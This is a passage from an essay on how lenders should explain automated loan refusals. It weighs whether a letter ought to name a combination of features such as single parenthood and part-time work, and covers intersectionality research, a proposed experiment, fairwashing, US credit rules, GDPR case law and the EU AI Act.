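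One interviewee, whose email address was the same as their legal name, thought that purchases and browsing history "would tell you quite a bit more". The email address identifies the person and the browsing history shows what they are like, and either may be fairly harmless without the other. This is a good reason to expect an interaction in the privacy sense of sensitivity, but it doesn't apply to a refusal letter, because the lender and the applicant both know who the applicant is.

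People may also misjudge what a combination reveals. Participants rated age, gender and postcode as the least identifying of the four sets. Latanya Sweeney used the same facts, but with a full date of birth instead of age, to find the governor's hospital records.

### People with several stigmatised identities

Psychologists know more about how several stigmas combine, but they have mostly studied how others treat stigmatised people. The "double jeopardy" hypothesis, named after Frances Beale's phrase, holds that someone in two subordinated groups is treated worse than someone in only one. In 2006, Jennifer Berdahl and Celia Moore surveyed employees of five organisations in Canada and the United States and found that women from ethnic minorities reported more harassment overall than minority men, white women or white men. This supports double jeopardy but doesn't show that the harms compound,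 because sexual harassment and ethnic harassment could simply add up.

Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and Richard Eibach proposed a different account in *Intersectional Invisibility* (2008). They argue that people tend to picture a typical Black person as a man and a typical woman as white, so Black women seem untypical of both groups and others overlook them. This can protect Black women from some hostility, which often targets the people who seem most typical of a group, but it also leads others to forget, misrepresent or fail to listen to them. On this account, only some harms should grow with each added identity.

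Experiments support both ideas in different situations. Amanda Sesko and Monica Biernat showed in 2010 that white participants were worse at recognising Black women's faces they had already seen and at remembering which remarks Black women had made in a discussion. Robert Livingston, Ashleigh Rosette and Ella Washington found in 2012 that people rated white women and Black men lower for leading assertively, but not Black women. In the same year, Rosette and Livingston found that when a company failed, people judged Black women leaders more harshly than Black men or white women. Being both Black and a woman protected leaders in one setting and counted against them in another, so we cannot use a general rule about multiple stigma to predict how a combination of features will affect people in a refusal letter.

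In a 1991 study of how people take criticism, Jennifer Crocker and colleagues gave women negative feedback from a man. Women who knew he held sexist views blamed his prejudice and felt less depressed than women who got the same feedback from a man without such views. A refused loan applicant might react similarly. A letter that mentions only low pay may feel like a judgment of their worth, but if it also mentions ethnic origin, they can blame the lender. Mentioning both would then hurt less than the two separate hurts added together, and perhaps less than mentioning low pay alone.

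Michael Schmitt, Nyla Branscombe and Tom Postmes, by contrast, reported in 2003 that women felt worse when sexism seemed widespread than when it seemed to be one man's attitude. A letter that cites two stigmatised facts might similarly convince an applicant that they will meet the same treatment everywhere. This makes Singh and colleagues' hypothesis plausible, but Crocker's view also makes the opposite hypothesis plausible. Both arguments assume that studies of face-to-face prejudice apply to letters from a lender.

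### An experiment that would test compounding

A two-by-two experiment could answer this question for a given pair of features, such as single parenthood and part-time work. Researchers would recruit single parents who work part-time and whom a lender has just refused. The lender would have approved each of them after any one of four changes: a second adult in the household, full-time work, a smaller loan or a longer repayment period. The lender would send each person one of four letters at random, each listing two of these changes.

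| Letter | Changes it lists |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | Smaller loan, longer repayment period |
| Single parenthood only | Second adult in the household, smaller loan |
| Part-time work only | Full-time work, smaller loan |
| Both features | Second adult in the household, full-time work |

All four letters are true, so the researchers don't have to deceive refused applicants, though they should still ask for consent beforehand. The letters have the same length and form, but they also need the same tone. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) found that the tone of an AI's explanation could influence people's decisions, and that older people were more susceptible. The researchers could score the wording automatically, as *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* does, and rewrite any letter that was warmer or colder than the rest.

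Each person then rates how hurt, ashamed, insulted and judged they feel on scales from 0 to 10, and the average is the measure of hurt. Sliders are better than a few whole-number options because rounding can create interactions. Fairness needs its own question, since hurt and fairness can move in opposite directions. It would also be worth asking whether people would apply to the same lender again, because about 40% of the job applicants in Olckers and colleagues' survey said they would not reapply to an employer that had given no explanation.

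These invented averages show what the possible results would mean:

| Result | Neither | Single parenthood | Part-time work | Both | The sum predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pair hurts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| The pair hurts more than the sum | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| The effects add up | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| The second mention adds nothing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The second mention softens the first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

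The first two rows would support compounding, and the first is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The other three would count against compounding for this pair. Crocker's result suggests the last one when one of the features lets the reader blame the lender. If either feature alone scored 9, the scale would leave no room for an excess, and the experiment would have to start again with a milder pair.

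The experiment needs many more people than most of the studies above had. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the researchers need about 100 readers per letter for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two letters. For the same chance of detecting a one-point excess in the pair, they need about 200 per letter, or 800 in all, because the excess is calculated from four averages, each with its own uncertainty.

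If the researchers find no significant excess, they still can't conclude that the effects are additive, just as Lima and colleagues couldn't. The 2026 study of hiring systems addressed this problem by setting in advance the largest interaction that would count as negligible, then testing whether the data ruled out anything larger. With a limit of one point here, about 860 readers would give the researchers an 80% chance of confirming that the effects are additive, if they are.

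Testing one pair of features can't show why they hurt more together than the sum of their separate effects, because any two pieces of bad news might do the same. To check, the researchers could repeat the experiment with two unwelcome facts that have no link to stigma, such as a recent late payment and a short time in the current job. If that pair shows the same excess, intersectionality doesn't explain it.

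Researchers could also compare pairs of features with different histories, such as origin and sex for migrant women, and language and sex for Finnish-speaking men in Finland. They could also remind some participants of past discrimination. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), some participants were randomly chosen to read about it before they judged hiring or bail algorithms. If a similar reminder made the combined letter hurt more but barely changed reactions to letters citing only one feature, that would be direct evidence for Singh and colleagues' unstated premise.

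## Should an explanation name the combination?

Until somebody runs such an experiment, lenders have to write refusal letters without knowing whether two facts together hurt an applicant more than the sum of their separate effects. Either naming the combination or omitting it can harm the reader.

### One refusal, four letters

Take the lender whose model deducts 10 points from single parents who work part-time, and nothing from people with only one of those features. A single mother who works part-time asks for €8,000. She scores 50, and the pass mark is 55. With a partner or a full-time job she would have scored 60, and the lender would also have approved a loan of €6,000. It could send any of these letters without stating anything false:

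| Approach | What the lender writes | LEx level |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both facts out | "We could not lend you €8,000, but we would have approved €6,000." | Layer 2, for the loan amount only |
| List them separately | "The main reasons were that you are a single parent and that you work part-time." | Layer 1 |
| Name the combination | "Our model marks people down if they are single parents and also work part-time. Neither fact counts by itself. We would have approved you with a partner or with a full-time job." | Layer 2 |
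| Add advice | The same, then "You could ask your employer for full-time hours." | Layer 3 |

The letter about the loan amount is the gentlest. She can act on it the same day, and anyone else who reads it learns only that she wanted to borrow money. But she will probably conclude that she asked for too much. She has no reason to suspect that her family situation counted, so she can't challenge the decision on that ground or look for a lender that ignores it.

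The separate list gives her something to challenge. In Britain, for example, she might argue indirect sex discrimination. But it looks like two separate deductions, so she may think that a full-time job would remove only one of them, when changing either fact would cancel the whole deduction. The list also puts the two facts side by side, so it doesn't spare her any hurt that seeing them together might cause.

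The letter that names the combination corrects the mistake, but it also contains a blunt sentence about her life, which she could read as a hint that she should find a partner.

The advice deals with only half of the problem, because no lender can decently tell someone to find a partner. It also assumes she has childcare, which she may not. It might not even work, because one action often changes several features at once, as Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. If she has to change employers to get full-time hours, her length of employment drops to zero, and a model that uses this feature may refuse her again.

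Singh and colleagues give no rule for choosing which letter to send. By analogy with their credit example, the lender may name the combination but should hold back the advice unless she asks for it. If it is inappropriate even to mention the two facts, LEx leaves the lender only a bare refusal or the letter about the loan amount. That letter fits the framework badly because it gives a full contrastive explanation of one feature and no explanation of two others. The layers grade how much a lender explains about the features it mentions, but the difficulty here is deciding which features to mention.

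### Saying less and saying more

The obvious reason for an explanation to say less is to spare people's feelings. Nobody has shown that naming this pair of features together hurts more than the sum of naming each, but even that sum is a reason for care. However, she already knows that she is a single parent, and she learns from the letter only that this counted in the decision.

Privacy is a stronger reason not to name the combination. A letter may be seen by a parent who shares the flat, a colleague who glances at the screen, or a former partner who still gets post at the address. A refusal letter could reveal a separation that the applicant hasn't told her family about. But this risk supports a safer channel more than a shorter explanation. The lender can put the reasons behind a login and send a letter that says only that they are there.

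Length also matters, because models can use hundreds of features, and Barocas and colleagues accept that a list of every possible change would overwhelm people. Enough detailed explanations would also let outsiders reconstruct the model, and lenders fear that this would expose trade secrets and help applicants game the score.

The main argument for saying more is that people can't dispute a reason they have never heard. If the applicant knew about the combination, she might answer that her mother looks after the children, that her hours are about to rise, or that the rule mostly affects women. An omission can also mislead someone later. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that she should raise her income and reduce her debt, but not that length of employment counts. She changes jobs to earn more and is rejected again. Similarly, a single mother with a full-time job who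 doesn't know about the combination might cut her hours a month before she applies.

The two sides conflict most sharply over protected attributes and their proxies. Singh and colleagues use these features to illustrate high sensitivity, and they are also the ones a lender is most likely to be using unlawfully. A designer who removes painful reasons from letters will therefore tend to remove the best evidence of discrimination. Someone who gets a hurtful letter knows about it and can complain, but if no letter mentions a discriminatory rule, the lender can go on using it to refuse people who never find out. In high-stakes decisions, that seems a good reason to disclose reasons by default and apply tact to the wording, timing and channel.

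### Choosing the convenient reason

A lender that leaves out a painful reason may be acting kindly or hiding something, and the applicant can't tell which from the letter. Researchers call such concealment fairwashing. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues defined it in 2019 as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values, and showed how to automate it. Their program generates many short lists of rules that imitate an unfair model, then looks for one that agrees with most of the model's decisions but treats groups more equally. On standard datasets about income and reoffending, it found lists that closely matched the original model and looked considerably fairer. A company could publish such a list as its explanation.

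Those lists are slightly wrong because they only approximate the model. Counterfactual explanations can leave out the combination and still be accurate. Suppose a lender refuses 200 single parents who work part-time, and a smaller loan would have changed the result for all of them. It can send each of them a letter saying so. Every letter would be accurate, but a journalist who collected them would find no mention of family or working hours. The journalist would have to compare decisions and notice that part-time workers with partners were approved for €8,000.

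Barocas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of "feature-highlighting" explanations, which pick out a few features. A counterfactual usually cites the features that are easiest to change, so that the applicant knows what to do next. A "principal reason", the kind that American credit law requires, cites the features that counted most against the applicant, whether or not she can change them. For the single mother, the easiest change is the loan amount, but the biggest deduction came from the combination. Two honest lenders using the same model could therefore give her different reasons.

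This leaves whoever picks the method with a good deal of power. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that has to decide which loan its counterfactual should lead to, and might choose the interest rate that earns it the most. The single mother's lender could likewise tell her that a longer repayment period would bring approval, if that is true, and collect more interest when she takes the suggestion. Barocas and colleagues also warn that counterfactuals that leave out fixed characteristics such as race can lead people to think the outcome was under their control.

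Its minimum remedy is for decision makers to disclose how they generate explanations. If the lender had to publish a rule such as "we cite the smallest change in loan terms", everyone would know that its letters never mention family status, whatever the model does. A more ambitious idea is a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's, to explain in the applicant's interest. This creates what the paper calls an autonomy paradox. To know whether full-time work is realistic advice for this applicant, the lender would have to ask about her childcare, health and relatives, and she may value her privacy more than better advice.

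### What lenders have to disclose

As Barocas and colleagues described the American rules in 2019, a creditor must state specific reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. These must be the actual reasons and include every principal factor. But the creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A lender that sent only the letter about the loan amount would break these rules. One that listed the two facts separately would probably comply, and the rules don't require it to explain that neither fact counts alone.

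The official commentary suggests finding the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average, either among people at or just above the pass mark or among all applicants. The lender then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. This works for a scorecard that gives points for each feature separately. In this lender's model, neither single parenthood nor part-time work lowers the score by itself, so the method shows no shortfall from them unless the lender treats the combination as a separate factor.

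The anti-discrimination law that requires these notices also forbids lenders to count marital status against an applicant, so an American lender that wrote "single parent" in a notice would be supplying evidence against itself. The duty to give reasons therefore somewhat discourages lenders from acting on forbidden ones, provided that they state their reasons honestly.

The leading judgment on the General Data Protection Regulation is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit.

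The court held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because she must be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision. She must also be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court said that for profiling like this, a national judge might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The court also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule that generally let trade secrets defeat such requests.

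The letter that names the combination fits this judgment best, since it identifies the data and explains what would have changed the result. The letter about the loan amount should not be enough, because the applicant couldn't tell from it that the lender had used her family status. A lender might argue that it, too, describes a change that would have brought approval, but that doesn't make up for the omission. The separate list is a closer case, because it identifies the data but misdescribes how the model used them. The agency's remark about equal weights shows how uninformative such a list can be.

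These GDPR rights cover decisions that software makes alone. A lender can't avoid them just by buying a score and signing off on the result. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of an earlier ruling, from 2023, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions a person makes using a system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone adversely affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, and only where no other EU law already provides it. Loan applicants have a similar right under the new consumer credit directive, so Article 86 should matter more to people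 refused a job or a benefit.

The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records that the EU amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus, a law published on 24 July. The amended text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but postpones the main high-risk chapter to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so under the amended text it seems to apply already. But the postponed chapter includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the delay as covering "the rules on high-risk AI systems" in general. Someone refused a job this month would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

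Under all of these EU laws, a refused applicant gets an explanation of her own result only if she asks for one. None of them clearly requires the lender to name the combination in its first letter.

### Explanations that people can answer

Writers who draw on intersectionality mostly favour fuller explanations, though for a different purpose from Singh and colleagues. In *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) want explanations to build "response-ability", the capacity to evaluate an AI system critically and respond to it. They want designers to centre marginalised people's perspectives and to explain a system's purpose and setting as well as its model. They also suggest that designers ask whom an explanation benefits and "What is left unexplained?"

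That last question is a good test of the four letters. In the letter about the loan amount, the lender doesn't explain its treatment of single parents. Even in the letter that names the combination, it doesn't say why its model has this rule or whether anyone checked the rule for bias against women. The emphasis on response is also a reason not to lead with advice, which encourages the applicant to change herself rather than dispute the rule.

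Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, are more specific about what to do with an explanation. Their framework, RR-XAI, separates bias that a system produces from inequality that it mirrors. They take the distinction from the mathematician Paola Lopez, who studied an algorithm that Austria's public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances. The algorithm counted being a woman and having care responsibilities as disadvantages, and people with low predicted chances got no support. Lopez argues that if women's chances really were lower, the data accurately mirrored an unjust society, and correcting the data would not remove the injustice. But the system also introduced a distortion by recording gender as either male or female, although Austrian law recognises other identities.

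Fahimi and colleagues link the two kinds of bias to the philosopher Nancy Fraser's two dimensions of justice. Bias that the system produces calls for recognition, meaning that people and institutions acknowledge that the system misused an identity, then correct the misuse or go to court. Inequality that the system mirrors calls for redistribution, a change in who has resources.

They illustrate this with two invented letters, each citing the three features that SHAP ranks highest. The first cites a job applicant's insufficient experience in the industry, her attendance at an all-female college and her inability to program in Java. The college is an obvious proxy for gender, and under European law she might use the letter to establish a presumption of discrimination, which the employer would then have to rebut. The second cites the age of a loan applicant's bank account, her four credit cards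 and her lack of a property loan. Women have historically owned less property, so the last reason also carries information about gender, but she would need to know that history to see it. Fahimi and colleagues treat this use of the feature as lawful and accurate, so here they seek the remedy in society rather than in the model.

Neither paper gives a lender much help in writing a single refusal letter. Klumbytė and colleagues offer a short research agenda and want designers to work case by case and resist scaling up, which a lender with thousands of refusals can't easily do. Fahimi and colleagues help more, since they print letters, but they take their contents as given. They don't ask how it feels to read that your college counted against you, and they acknowledge that their examples cover only gender. SHAP would also list single parenthood and part-time work as separate items, so the combination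 would disappear before anyone could diagnose it.

The diagnosis is also hard to apply to the single mother. If single parents who work part-time really do default more often, the model reflects an existing inequality, and the remedy might be cheaper childcare. If the lender's records exaggerate the risk, the system produces the bias. She can't tell which from any of the four letters, because the answer depends on the lender's repayment data. Fahimi and colleagues concede that the line is hard to draw even in their own hiring example, which could count as either kind.

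Even so, they give a reason to name the combination that holds whether or not this applicant can do anything about it. They propose that people share their explanations with civil society organisations, some of which already collect cases of algorithmic discrimination. One letter about single parenthood and part-time work proves little, but 50 letters from the same lender would show a policy. The letters can serve this purpose only if the lender names the combination in them. In *Careful Explanations*, State and Fahimi observe that people who suspect discrimination often ask whether a man would have received the same treatment. The single mother can ask such a question about her own circumstances only if something in the letter prompts it.

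### Can a designer imagine the recipient?

Singh and colleagues suggest that designers make these choices impartially by adopting the political philosopher John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own circumstances. They add that designers from a dominant culture especially need to set aside what they know from their own lives.

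The procedure helps compare the four letters. A designer who might turn out to be the lender's shareholder, a single mother who would be hurt to see the combination named, or a single mother with a strong discrimination claim would reject a rule that always hides the combination, because only the shareholder reliably gains from it. The designer would also reject a rule that forces the full text on everyone, and would naturally choose to let each applicant decide how much to read.

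It works less well for the question LEx needs to answer, which is how sensitive the combination is. Rawls allowed people behind the veil to know general facts about society, but nobody has established how single parents react to such letters. A designer who forgets being married and well paid still doesn't know what it is like to be neither. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib raised a similar objection in the 1980s. She argued that other people disappear behind the veil as concrete individuals with particular histories, so there is nobody left whose point of view one could take. Standpoint theory, on which Klumbytė and colleagues rely, gives another reason for doubt, since it holds that people in marginalised positions can often see how power works in ways that others miss.

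Rawls has feminist defenders too. Susan Moller Okin argued in 1989 that someone who takes the original position seriously has to consider everyone's position in turn, which requires empathy and a willingness to listen to very different people. On her reading, a designer using the veil of ignorance needs to ask other people questions. Singh and colleagues advise suspending one's own knowledge but do not include that step.

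Psychological evidence also favours asking. In 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments on predicting other people's feelings, attitudes and preferences. Telling participants to imagine the other person's perspective did not make them more accurate overall, whereas letting them talk to that person did. The experiments were not about refusal letters, but they suggest that a designer who tries hard to imagine the recipient's perspective may still be guessing, even if they feel confident.

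### Asking the people concerned

One way to ask is to make affected people co-designers, as Klumbytė and colleagues recommend. A dozen single parents could tell a lender in an afternoon whether "the only adult in your household" is kinder than "a single parent", or whether both are worse than "your household and working hours". A dozen people is a small and probably unusual sample, so the lender would still need to test the wording on a larger group to learn how most applicants would react. The lender might also ask the parents only to choose between phrases, without letting them question the rule that the phrases describe.

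Letting applicants ask for detail avoids having to guess how much they want. LEx already allows this, and American rules permit something similar, since a creditor may either send its reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. Barocas and colleagues describe interactive tools that let people try out changes and see the effect, and Fahimi and colleagues mention one from a leading German credit agency. A single mother who entered full-time work and then a partner in such a tool would discover the combination for herself, in private and at her own pace.

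Its weakness is that few recipients would ask for more, because the letter about the loan amount looks complete. Getting an answer can also be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information, and more than five years later she was still in court trying to get it.

An applicant may not suspect that a combination of facts decided her case, so the lender's first letter can say what kind of reason it is holding back. The lender could write: "Two facts about your household and your work, taken together, decided this. You can read them here, and you can contest the decision." She would then know that a combination decided the case and that she can ask for more, while anyone reading over her shoulder would learn little. She should be able to get the full reason in one step, for free and without justifying the request. The lender can leave out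 advice until she wants it.

Some applicants still won't look for the reason they were refused, and no letter can help them directly. The lender must therefore record the actual reason for every refusal, including reasons no applicant requests, so that a regulator can compare the records with the letters. The regulator would also need to know applicants' ethnicity to see whether the hidden reasons fall mostly on one ethnic group. The AI Omnibus now lets companies process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in any AI system, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it does not require them to look for bias.
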